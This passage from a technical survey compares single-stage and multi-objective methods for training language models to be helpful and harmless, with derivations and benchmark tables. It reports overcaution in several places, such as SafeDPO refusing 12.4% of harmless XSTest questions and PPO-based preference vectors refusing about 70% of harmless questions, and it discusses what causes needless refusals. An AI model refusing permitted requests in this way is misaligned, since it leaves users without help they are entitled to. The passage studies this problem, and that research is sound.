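At the same margin, the second and last rows differ only in the swapped pairs, because the filtered dataset contains every pair that SafeDPO keeps in its original order. Adding the swapped pairs raises the harmless ratio by 35 points and lowers helpfulness by about 4 points. Filtering alone does little for safety because the model never learns to avoid the harmful answers that people found more useful.

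In the third row, the margin raised the harmless ratio by 17 points, tripled helpfulness and brought the model within 4 points of SafeDPO, which is more than the modest effect on the baselines that Kim and colleagues describe. Without the margin, SafeDPO was only about as safe and helpful as their Safe RLHF model. The swap seems to account for most of SafeDPO's improvement over ordinary DPO, and the margin for most of its lead over Safe RLHF.

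SafeDPO's lead is clear under these scorers. In a separate listing, it has a harmless ratio of 96.87% and a helpfulness of 4.61, compared with 88.97% and 4.23 for Safe RLHF and 89.60% and 2.80 for the released SACPO model. Over three training runs, helpfulness averaged 4.38 (standard error 0.11) for SafeDPO and 3.25 (standard error 0.54) for Safe RLHF. Human annotators, however, found SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally safe.

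SafeDPO also trains much faster. Training took 23 minutes on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs, while Safe RLHF needed almost ten hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models.

SafeDPO worked with the same settings on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. Harmless ratios ranged from 95.50% to 97.88%, with no clear trend by size. Helpfulness scores were between 4.29 and 4.86, except for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.60. SafeDPO's safety therefore carries over across these models, but the results do not establish that larger models lose less helpfulness, because the models differ in more than size and Kim and colleagues did not train baselines at each size.

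According to the cost model, even the best of these models breaks the strict rule on about one prompt in fifty. The ideal model has zero probability of breaking it, but training only moves a model closer to that ideal.

### Three related methods

Three other methods train on safety labels in a single stage. Their developers all trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, but only the BSO team also used its test prompts.

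| Method | Training pairs | Where its developers scored it |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts and XSTest |
| BFPO | 30,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF and 30,000 from UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval and outside safety benchmarks |
| BSO | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts |
| Suan | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Outside benchmarks for safety, refusals and quality |

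SafeDPO is the only one of the four methods that another of these teams retested. The BSO team tested it on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, and the Suan team tested it on outside benchmarks. None of the four papers reports scores for BFPO or Suan on the dataset's own test prompts, so neither can be plotted on the same trade-off curve as SafeDPO.

### BFPO: one ranking from two kinds of label

*Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Torr and colleagues, 2024) combines helpfulness and safety into one global ranking. Safe and helpful answers rank highest, followed by safe but unhelpful ones. Unsafe answers rank below both, with the more helpful ones last because their harmful detail is more useful.

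Their method, BFPO, gives each pair a target gap g. With a as the more helpful answer, b as the less helpful one, and S equal to 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one,

g = 1.5·S(a) − 0.5·S(b) − α

The usual setting is α = 0.5, which gives four targets:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | BFPO target | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 | Keep, with margin |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 | Keep |
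| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 | Drop |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 | Swap, with margin |

A negative target tells the model to favor the less helpful answer. The loss is the squared distance from the target:

BFPO loss = E[(log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x)) − g/β)²]

BFPO's squared loss also penalizes gaps larger than the target, so its ideal gap is finite, whereas SafeDPO's is infinite. In the three-answer example, with β = 1 and every pair equally common, the ideal model would still give the harmful answer a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.49 for the safe and helpful answer and 0.35 for the refusal. The experiments use β = 0.01, which turns a target of 1 into a log-probability gap of 100, so in practice the ideal model would almost never give the harmful answer.

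Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a particular combined reward. At α = 0.5, their general formula gives

(S + S̄ − 1) · (H + ½)

where S̄ is the average safety of the model's answers and H is the chance that an answer beats another of the model's answers on helpfulness. For a safe answer the first factor is positive, so more helpfulness earns more reward. For an unsafe answer it is negative (unless the model is already perfectly safe), so more helpfulness makes things worse. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the model in training, whereas the experiments use stored pairs.

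The researchers trained Mistral-7B on a mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary requests whose answers they treated as safe. They measured helpfulness with AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates, and safety with a classifier applied to the model's answers to four sets of harmful or toxic prompts.

| Method and data | Helpfulness | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data only | 10.99% | 62.94% |
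| DPO, safety data only | 4.34% | 96.91% |
| DPO, both | 14.71% | 39.71% |
| IPO, both | 13.15% | 89.76% |
| BFPO, both | 13.33% | 95.24% |

IPO, a variant of DPO, also aims for a fixed gap but uses the same one for every pair. BFPO's advantage over IPO comes only partly from its ranking. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the two datasets at random and set α to 0, BFPO scored 15.59% on helpfulness and 88.76% on safety, slightly less safe than IPO. Drawing equal batches from each dataset raised safety to 92.87%, and setting α to 0.5 brought it to 95.24%. The ranking itself seems to have mainly improved helpfulness.

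The shift α controls the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of harmless answers from 87.39% to 96.66% and reduced helpfulness from 13.61% to 7.21%. Most of the safety gain came from raising α to 0.5, and most of the helpfulness loss came from raising it further.

BFPO can also make a finished chatbot safer with little training. Zhang and colleagues gave 9,000 harmful PKU-SafeRLHF prompts to Zephyr-7B-beta, a chat model built on Mistral, and used other models to label its answers. About 1,500 prompts produced harmful answers. Ten minutes of training on those raised the share of harmless answers from 62.94% to 88.79% and helpfulness from 10.99% to 14.41%.

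### BSO: deriving the margin from a penalty

*BSO* calls SafeDPO's margin heuristic, because Kim and colleagues added it to strengthen training instead of deriving it from the objective. Its own derivation starts from a finite penalty M on unsafe answers. With s equal to 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, the ideal model satisfies

u = R(x, a) − R(x, b) − M·(s(a) − s(b))

for every pair, where u is the same quantity as in SafeDPO but a is now the answer that annotators found more helpful. The rankings reveal the reward gap, since e^(−(R(x, a) − R(x, b))) is the chance that b beats a divided by the chance that a beats b. The task is then to make a ratio computed from the model,

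r = e^(−(u + M·(s(a) − s(b))))

match that ratio of chances. This is density-ratio matching.

A Bregman divergence measures the mismatch. It is the vertical distance between a convex curve and its tangent at the model's ratio, measured at the data's ratio. This distance is zero only if the ratios are equal, so every convex curve gives a usable loss. A logistic curve gives −log σ(u + M·(s(a) − s(b))), which is SafeDPO's loss with M in place of Δ. The margin is therefore the size of the penalty for harm. With M = 3 in the toy case, the ideal model gives the harmful answer 9% of the time.

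However, this derivation does not cover the training that the BSO team ran. It relies on the original helpfulness rankings, where the ideal gap is finite because the harmful answer sometimes wins and sometimes loses. A large M makes training unstable, so the team swaps and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, then adds a moderate M. After the swap, the safe answer always wins, so the ideal gap is infinite for any M. Like Δ, M then only changes how training approaches that gap.

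BSO's practical novelty is how strongly it weights each pair in training. Under the logistic curve, the weight is r/(1 + r), which starts at 0.5 for a pair with matching labels and never exceeds 1. BSO's preferred curve gives (r^(1+k) + r^(−k))/4, which also starts at 0.5 but grows without limit. With the best settings, M = 30 and k = 0.2, the printed formula gives a safe-unsafe pair a starting weight of about 10^15. The team caps the size of each update, which keeps the numbers finite, but in any batch containing a safe-unsafe pair, the other pairs would have almost no influence. This seems at odds with the stated aim of keeping pairs with matching labels to stabilize training.

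With the unified Beaver scorers, BSO scored higher than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmless ratio, for a 0.5-billion Qwen model and a 3-billion Llama model. BSO also came first on the Llama model when DeepSeek-V4 was the judge. The lead was smaller on Llama, but its size is hard to state because the paper plots these results without printing the values. The results also depend heavily on the settings M and k. Harmlessness dropped once M reached 40, and both scores collapsed when k reached 0.6. The team chose M and k for the Qwen model using the same scorers as in the main comparison, which favors BSO somewhat.

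### Suan: stopping sooner

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, try to fix two faults they find in DPO and SafeDPO. The first is over-refusal. The second is that the DPO loss depends only on the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, so training can make the preferred answer less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. If the log-probability of the preferred answer drops by 20 and that of the rejected one by 120, the difference counts as a gain of 100, even though the lost probability goes to text that nobody ranked.

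Instead of deriving a loss from an ideal model, they decide how hard each pair should push and work backwards:

Suan loss = E[−log σ(log π(a|x) − log π(b|x) + τ) + β·(D(a) + D(b))]

where D(y) = log cosh(½·log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))) is zero when an answer is as likely as under the reference model and grows as its probability moves in either direction. Because D applies to each answer separately, the model pays for letting the preferred one become less likely.

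The constant τ, set to 1, has the opposite sign to SafeDPO's margin. The push is 0.27 when the two answers are equally likely and falls to 0.002 once the preferred answer is 150 times as likely as the other. At that ratio, SafeDPO's push with Δ = 10 and β = 0.1 would still be almost at full strength.

Cherednichenko and Klypa trained eight base models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on Alpaca and then on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They used the safety labels to put safe answers ahead of unsafe ones. These are averages over the eight models, with attacks from HarmBench, harmless requests from OR-Bench and quality scores for AlpacaEval prompts:

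| Method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 39.6% | 1.9% | 4.31 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 31.7% | 3.93 |
| IPO | 26.3% | 4.0% | 4.30 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 20.6% | 3.15 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 4.0% | 4.37 |

Suan blocks far more attacks than IPO at the same refusal rate. But it lets through more than twice as many attacks as DPO or SafeDPO, so it makes a different tradeoff from those two and is not safer than them.

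The SafeDPO figures probably reflect poor training settings as much as the method. On Gemma-2, SafeDPO's quality score fell to 2.13, below the untuned base model's 2.81, and its accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, dropped from 64% to 33%, which suggests that training damaged the model rather than just making it cautious. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small add-on weights at a learning rate of 0.0002, whereas Kim and colleagues used 0.000001. Add-on weights usually need a higher rate, but a margin that keeps training updates near their maximum strength makes a poorly chosen rate riskier. Suan's own settings came from tests on three benchmarks that also appear in the final comparison.

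### A strict rule or an average limit

Kim and colleagues argue that a limit on average harm lets some harmful answers through, so it is unsuitable where "even small violations may lead to significant risks". They also see this limit as a convenient substitute for the original goal, and argue that it is unnecessary now that one DPO run can target that goal directly.

Those who use an average limit mostly don't dispute the goal. They chose the average because it is easier to enforce. It can be estimated and corrected during training, and the developer can tighten or relax the limit. The average can also be tested. Chittepu and colleagues agree that high-stakes uses may need strong guarantees, but they offer a high-confidence test of the average. No such test can confirm a strict rule, because a model that gives 800 harmless answers in a row could still have a true harm rate of almost 0.4%.

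*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a newer, intermediate method, RAD, that compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. This makes a few very harmful answers harder to miss.

The other argument for an average limit is that it causes fewer needless refusals. Kim and colleagues accept this argument. SafeDPO refused 12.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF, and they attribute the difference to the strict rule. The theory gives little support for that explanation. Under the strict rule, the ideal model would answer harmless questions, because helpful answers are allowed and earn more reward than refusals. Needless refusals are more likely to come from a network that fails to distinguish harmless questions from harmful ones and from training that strongly favors caution. In the Suan experiments, ordinary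 DPO on safe-unsafe pairs refused even more harmless requests than SafeDPO did.

A more basic problem with the strict rule is that it treats every unsafe label alike. An insult and a bomb recipe both get a reward of minus infinity, and so does a safe answer that an annotator mislabelled as unsafe. A cost model at least assigns higher costs to more harmful answers if it has learned the difference. A developer could use the severity grades in the full PKU-SafeRLHF release to ban severe harm outright and limit the average amount of milder harm, but none of these four methods uses the grades.

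## Multi-objective methods that draw a whole trade-off curve

With an average limit or a strict rule, the developer decides before training how much harm to accept. Multi-objective methods set no limit and offer a range of trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness, one for each choice of preference weights. Some train a separate model for each choice of weights, and others train once and let the user change the weights afterwards.

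Most of them aim for the model that maximizes a weighted score under the usual KL penalty. With a weight of w on helpfulness, the score is

w·R(x, y) + (1 − w)·g(x, y)

where g is the safety score. Safe RLHF's score has the same form with w = 1/(1 + λ), so weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 match fixed multipliers of 0.25, 1 and 4. In the three-answer example, with β = 1, they give these ideal models:

| Weight on helpfulness | Harmful and detailed | Safe and helpful | Refusal | Average reward | Average safety |
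|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 1.29 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.83 |

The last two columns trace a trade-off curve. The method does not rule out the first row, where the model gives the harmful answer almost half the time.

### MODPO: one objective as a margin on the other

Multi-objective RLHF runs reinforcement learning on the weighted score separately for each weight. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how DPO can reach the same ideal models. Their method, MODPO, first learns a score for one objective, usually safety. It then trains the chatbot on the helpfulness rankings and uses the safety score to correct them.

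The derivation follows that of DPO. The ideal model for weight w satisfies

w·R(x, y) + (1 − w)·g(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The helpfulness rankings depend only on R, so Zhou and colleagues solve for R and put the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, where Z(x) cancels. With a as the more helpful answer, b as the other, and

v = log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))

the loss is

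MODPO loss = −E[log σ((β/w)·v − ((1 − w)/w)·(g(x, a) − g(x, b)))]

The term with g is the margin. In an example with w = 0.5, annotators preferred the harmful answer to the safe and helpful one. The safety scores are −2 for the harmful answer and 1 for the safe one, so the margin is −3 and the expression inside σ is 2v + 3. Over many such comparisons, the loss is lowest when this expression equals the reward gap of 1, which gives v = −1. The model learns to make the harmful answer only 0.37 times as likely as the safe one, although most of the rankings it trains on favor the harmful answer. This margin determines which model is ideal, unlike SafeDPO's margin, which leaves the ideal model unchanged.

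Each weight w needs its own training run because w changes both the multiplier on v and the size of the margin. Chatbots trained at w = 0.8 and w = 0.2 minimize different losses, and no formula converts one chatbot into the other. The safety score doesn't depend on w, so Zhou and colleagues train it once and reuse it.

In MODPO's main experiments, the safety score comes from a DPO model trained on the harmlessness rankings, which is also the final model for w = 0. With that choice, MODPO is equivalent to ordinary DPO with a KL weight of β/w and a reference model whose log-probabilities are a weighted average of the starting model's and the harmless model's. When SACPO trains for safety first, its helpfulness step instead uses the harmless model alone as the reference.

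### A relabelled test and a human one

Zhou and colleagues used 10,000 pairs from BeaverTails and started from the reproduction of Alpaca-7B that generated the answers in those pairs. They tried helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. For the main test, they replaced the human rankings with rankings from the Peking University group's released reward and cost models. The same two models then scored the trained chatbots on about 500 test prompts.

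Relabelling makes the training labels match the scorers perfectly, so a bad result can't come from a disagreement between annotators and scorers. This makes it a clean test of the training method, but it also means that a good result doesn't show that people would find the answers helpful or safe.

One baseline was multi-objective RLHF. Another was an adaptation of rewarded soups, a method that Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023. It trains one model per objective and averages their parameters:

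merged parameters = w · (helpful model) + (1 − w) · (harmless model)

Two training runs are then enough to draw the whole curve. P-SACPO also averages parameters, but it trains its safer model starting from the helpful one. A third baseline, DPO loss weighting, trains on both sets of rankings at once and weights the two DPO losses.

Loss weighting sounds like MODPO but has a different target model. In the toy pair, the harmful answer wins 73% of the helpfulness comparisons and 5% of the harmlessness comparisons. With equal weights, loss weighting averages these to 39%, which makes the harmful answer 0.64 times as likely as the safe one, compared with 0.37 under MODPO. MODPO averages the scores instead of the percentages, so extreme harm has a larger effect on its result. If the harmful answer were far worse, the 5% could fall only to zero, which would barely change the loss-weighted average.

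MODPO's curve was at least as good as multi-objective RLHF's with a KL weight of either 0.1 or 0.5, and clearly better than those of the soups and loss weighting. MODPO generally did better on helpfulness, while multi-objective RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does well on harmlessness because refusing is an easy strategy to discover. With the KL weight at 0.5, MODPO's lead was larger, but its models had also drifted somewhat further from the reference model.

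The researchers tested each model ten times per pass through the data and plotted only the results that lay on a Pareto front. Choosing checkpoints this way makes every method look better than it is, and the effect is probably largest for methods whose scores fluctuate during training.

The other test used the original human rankings and compared only MODPO and multi-objective RLHF. GPT-4 judged harmlessness. GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness, because GPT-4's content policy prevented it from judging how helpful answers to dangerous prompts were. MODPO again had the better trade-off curve, measured by win rates against Alpaca-7B. It needed 4.0 GPU-hours per model, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF.

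### When the gradients conflict

Each training step follows a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves the objective fastest. Helpfulness and harmlessness have separate gradients, and a step along their weighted sum can make one objective worse even when another step would improve both.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, address this in a method called RACO. It needs no reward model. At each step it computes the gradients G₁ and G₂ of the two DPO losses and their weighted sum G₀. An earlier algorithm, conflict-averse gradient descent, then finds a mixture M = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ that protects whichever objective would otherwise gain least. The model moves along

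G₀ + c·|G₀|·M/|M|

where c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. RACO adds a cap, so that neither p₁ nor p₂ can exceed the user's weight for that objective.

A worked example in the paper shows why the cap matters. The user gives one objective a weight of 5% and the other 95%, but the uncapped algorithm devotes 69% of its correction to the minor objective. These are the losses after 100 steps, where lower is better:

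| Update | Minor objective | Major objective | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum only | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Uncapped correction | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Capped correction | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The capped version lies between the other two. It protects the minor objective better than the plain sum does, but its weighted total is slightly worse.

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Plain loss weighting also converges to such points, so in theory RACO can't reach any trade-offs that loss weighting couldn't. Its advantage must come from the path it takes during training, which may lead to a better point or make more progress before training stops. The proof also assumes exact gradients, while real training estimates them from small batches.

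For their safety experiments, Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails rankings and four starting models with about 4 billion parameters: base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They tried helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8 in steps of 0.15. They used two baselines, loss weighting and AMoPO, a 2025 method that adapts the loss weights during training. They did not include MODPO as a baseline. They object that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights, but this is incorrect because Zhou and colleagues train one reward model and reuse it.

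RACO had a better trade-off than the baselines on all four starting models when the released BeaverTails models scored the answers. At high harmlessness weights, it was sometimes slightly less harmless than the baselines but much more helpful. GPT-5.1 also compared the answers and judged them overall, giving priority to harmlessness. RACO won 51% to 79% of these comparisons on instruction-tuned Qwen3. On base Qwen3 and instruction-tuned Gemma 3, with a helpfulness weight of 0.2, it won 43% to 58%.

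The percentages are consistent with a test of 83 prompts, the number in Dai and colleagues' red-team set. With so few prompts, a win rate between about 39% and 61% is compatible with two equally good models. Only about a third of the 24 comparisons fall outside that range, all in RACO's favor. Chen and colleagues set c separately for different model families, from 0.4 to 0.8, so c would need some tuning for a new model.

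### GAPO: gradients of equal length

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. It starts from multiple-gradient descent (MGDA), a 2012 algorithm that moves along the shortest weighted average of the gradients, which improves every objective at the same rate. If the helpfulness gradient has length 3, the harmlessness gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles, MGDA gives 90% of the weight to harmlessness.

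Li and colleagues see a problem with this, because a long gradient suggests that an objective can still improve a lot. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, before averaging. Dividing by length always gives two objectives equal weights, because the shortest average of two equally long gradients is their midpoint. In the example, helpfulness then improves three times as fast as harmlessness.

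The preference-weighted form, P-GAPO, replaces the equal weights with the user's, so steps are no longer guaranteed to improve both objectives. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, no step can improve both, but with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 the gradients don't cancel, and the model keeps moving toward the favored objective. With exact gradients, it would move along the trade-off curve almost to the single-objective model, and its final balance would depend on when training stopped. Gradient noise reduces this effect, but a P-GAPO weight of 0.8 still isn't equivalent to a weight of 0.8 on the reward.

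Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B tuned on ordinary conversations, on the full PKU-SafeRLHF release. To save memory, they computed the balance between objectives from the gradients of the last layer only. The first-round Beaver reward and cost models supplied the training signal and also scored answers to about 8,200 test prompts:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless ratio |
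|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| PPO on helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| PPO on harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.48% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.64% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |
| GAPO, divided by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.19% |

GAPO beats Safe RLHF easily here, but the comparison is unfair to Safe RLHF because the starting model's average cost was −1.78, already below the limit of zero. Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier therefore falls quickly and Safe RLHF then mainly optimizes helpfulness. That is the correct behavior under a limit of zero, and a stricter limit, such as the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, would have required more harmlessness. GAPO's lead over plain MGDA better measures what rescaling the gradients adds, which is about 4 points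 on the harmless ratio and very little on helpfulness.

Because the same models trained and scored these chatbots, Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the chatbots with the starting model, using the same two sets of prompts as the SACPO experiments. The version of GAPO that divides by length beat Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did much better than the version that divides by length squared, although the two had similar Beaver scores.

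The researchers drew a curve for P-GAPO by training it with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and compared it with multi-objective RLHF and rewarded soups at the same weights. P-GAPO mostly did better than multi-objective RLHF at 0.4 and 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. Both methods' curves lay entirely beyond that of rewarded soups. Like MODPO, P-GAPO needs a separate training run for every point on the curve.

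### PARM: steering a frozen model

Training a model for each weight is impractical if every user wants a different balance. One solution is to leave the chatbot alone and influence its choice of words as it writes. GenARM, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with an autoregressive reward model, a language model trained on rankings so that it gives high probability to words that lead to preferred answers. At each word, or part of a word, the system multiplies two probabilities:

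new probability ∝ (chatbot's probability) · (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

Suppose the chatbot would begin with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time, and a reward model for harmlessness gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 1, multiplying each pair of probabilities gives 0.06 and 0.36, so after normalization the system begins with "Sorry" 86% of the time.

For two objectives, GenARM trains two reward models separately and weights their log-probabilities by the user's preferences. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single reward model that takes the preference weight as an input. The weight controls a small matrix inside the model's add-on parameters, while other add-on parameters stay the same for every weight. At each training step, PARM draws a random weight and minimizes the two ranking losses in that proportion, so one run covers the whole trade-off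 curve.

Lin and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with 8,000 pairs for training and 1,500 for testing. They trained the reward models from Alpaca-7B and used them to guide a frozen Alpaca-7B. They used the released reward and cost models to score the answers at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Besides GenARM, the baselines were rewarded soups and MOD, which trains one DPO model per objective and mixes their predictions word by word.

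The main measure was hypervolume, the area between a front and a reference point, which depends on the choice of that point. Another reported measure, the mean inner product, multiplies each preference weight by the matching score, adds the results, and averages the sums over all the weight combinations.

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 69.79 | 1.40 |
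| MOD | 89.96 | 2.15 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 0.80 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 2.59 |

PARM's hypervolume is 14.1% larger than GenARM's. Its points are also spread more evenly than GenARM's, which cluster and leave gaps, so PARM would give a user finer control over the trade-off.

Lin and colleagues treat the mean inner product as a measure of how well answers follow the user's weights. It is a poor measure because a model that ignored the weights would still score well if its helpfulness and harmlessness were both high. The measure also depends on the reward's arbitrary zero point.

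Most of PARM's gain over GenARM came from its new design for the add-on parameters rather than from merging GenARM's two reward models into one. When Lin and colleagues used an earlier, simpler design, PARM's hypervolume was 101.81, only 2.5% above GenARM's. PARM was also trained for two passes through the data, while each GenARM model had one, which may have helped.

The 7-billion-parameter reward models could also steer Alpaca-65B without retraining it. On that model, PARM scored 121.73 and GenARM scored 114.76, a gap of 6.1%. Steering slows generation because a second model has to run for every token. Lin and colleagues expect PARM to be faster than GenARM by a factor equal to the number of objectives, but in a separate test with three objectives, PARM took 39 seconds to generate 512 tokens and GenARM took 48. Much of that time goes to running the chatbot itself, which PARM doesn't speed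 up.

One example shows how the answer changes with the weights. A user asks how to commit insurance fraud without getting caught. With all the weight on helpfulness, the system lists ways to do it, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses and warns of jail. With equal weights, it offers steps to reduce the risk of getting caught, then recommends accurate claims, valid documentation and legal advice, which is safe but avoids the user's question.

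### Preference vectors: adding and subtracting parameters

Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, combine models by arithmetic on their parameters, as rewarded soups do, but they also train models to be bad. For each objective, they run DPO once on the normal rankings and once with every ranking reversed. The difference between the two results is a preference vector:

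helpfulness vector = (parameters of helpful model) − (parameters of unhelpful model)

A harmlessness vector comes from the harmless and harmful models in the same way. The user then adds both to the starting model:

final parameters = starting parameters + η₁ · (helpfulness vector) + η₂ · (harmlessness vector)

The scales η₁ and η₂ don't have to add up to one, so a user can turn up both objectives together. Changing them takes seconds and requires no training. Liang and colleagues tried all 25 combinations of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and found that the scores moved smoothly in the intended directions. They use 1 for both by default.

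The experiments started from Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each tuned on Alpaca and then trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. The unified Beaver models scored the results, and GPT-4o checked how often each model refused questions from TruthfulQA, a set of harmless factual questions. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B and includes BFPO, which combines helpfulness and safety into one ranking. In the last row, the vectors were built from models trained with PPO instead of DPO.

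| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 0.74 | −1.59 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% |
| Preference vectors from PPO | 2.47 | 5.93 | 69.8% |

Liang and colleagues describe their method's harmlessness as comparable to the baselines'. By these scores, it is about 2 points behind Safe RLHF and the soups on harmlessness, but it is slightly more helpful and makes half as many needless refusals. Human judges, who ranked the answers from best to worst, found a much larger advantage in helpfulness. Preference vectors had a helpfulness win rate of 77.5%, compared with 38.4% for the soups and 31.8% for Safe RLHF. The harmlessness win rates were 52.2%, 58.6% and 55.0%, respectively. The human test used only 10 sets of 10 questions, so the harmlessness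 differences may be due to chance.

The PPO version leads the table on both Beaver scores (the first two columns), yet it refuses seven in ten harmless questions. The scores don't reflect these refusals, which is a problem for every curve in this section that relies on them alone.

Liang and colleagues argue that the reversed models are necessary. Without them, the Llama-3.1-8B scores fell to 1.45 for helpfulness and 1.27 for harmlessness. But subtracting a roughly opposite model also makes the vector longer. Based on the angles they report, and assuming both models moved equally far from the starting point, the full vector is 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the one without reversal. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the bigger step, and a larger η would produce that step with half the training.

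The method needs four DPO runs, which took about 4 hours on eight H100 GPUs, compared with 19 hours for Safe RLHF and 31 for the soups. Adding an objective takes only two more runs. Each vector can be added separately, but it can still affect other objectives. When Liang and colleagues added vectors for honesty and supportive counselling to Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness dropped from 3.59 to 2.67.

### MI-EPO: the weight as part of the prompt

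The simplest way to specify the balance between objectives is to write their weights into the prompt. An existing method, MO-ODPO, trains a model to follow these weights. The model writes two answers to a prompt with random weights, a scoring model for each objective picks the better answer, and MO-ODPO trains the model on both choices using a weighted sum of DPO losses. In *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting model's answers often don't reflect the weights. Their scores vary widely at any one setting and overlap heavily between settings.

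Their method, MI-EPO, adds a term based on mutual information, which here measures how accurately someone could guess the weights from the answer. Take an answer y that the model wrote under weights w, and draw other weights w′ at random. The extra loss is

−log σ(β′·log(π(y|x, w)/π₀(y|x, w)) − β′·log(π(y|x, w′)/π₀(y|x, w′)))

Xie and colleagues hold the first logarithm fixed, so training can reduce this loss only by making the answer less likely under w′. Answers written for different weights then become easier to tell apart.

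The term applies whether or not the answers should differ. If someone asks for a cake recipe, the same answer is probably best at every weight, but MI-EPO still discourages the model from repeating it. It also pushes apart the answers for weights that are almost equal, although this is less common because the random draws favor the extremes. In about 41% of draws, one objective gets more than 90% of the weight.

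Xie and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, with 8,000 pairs for training and 2,000 for testing, and tried the same 11 weights as Lin and colleagues. They used two released reward models, with scores rescaled to similar ranges, both to guide training and to evaluate the results. The baselines included MO-ODPO, rewarded soups, and RiC, which puts target scores in the prompt and uses ordinary supervised training. The last column measures how much the scores vary at a fixed weight, so lower is better.

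| Method | Mean inner product | Hypervolume | Spread at a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-EPO | 1.01 | 2.70 | 0.29 |
| MO-ODPO | 0.82 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| RiC | 0.58 | 1.13 | 0.89 |
| Rewarded soups | 0.43 | 1.19 | 0.64 |

MI-EPO becomes MO-ODPO when β′ is zero, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the new term. Hypervolume rises by 75% in the paper's table, but by 68.8% in its text. The spread at a fixed weight falls by more than half, which is more direct evidence that the model now follows the weights.

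### Which results belong together

| Method | Training pairs | Starting model | Weights tried | Scorers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 10,000 from BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | 6 | Released reward and cost models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
| RACO | BeaverTails | Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two versions each | 5 | Released BeaverTails scoring models; GPT-5.1 |
| P-GAPO | PKU-SafeRLHF, full release | Mistral-7B-SFT | 4 | First-round Beaver models |
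| PARM | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Alpaca-7B | 11 | Released reward and cost models |
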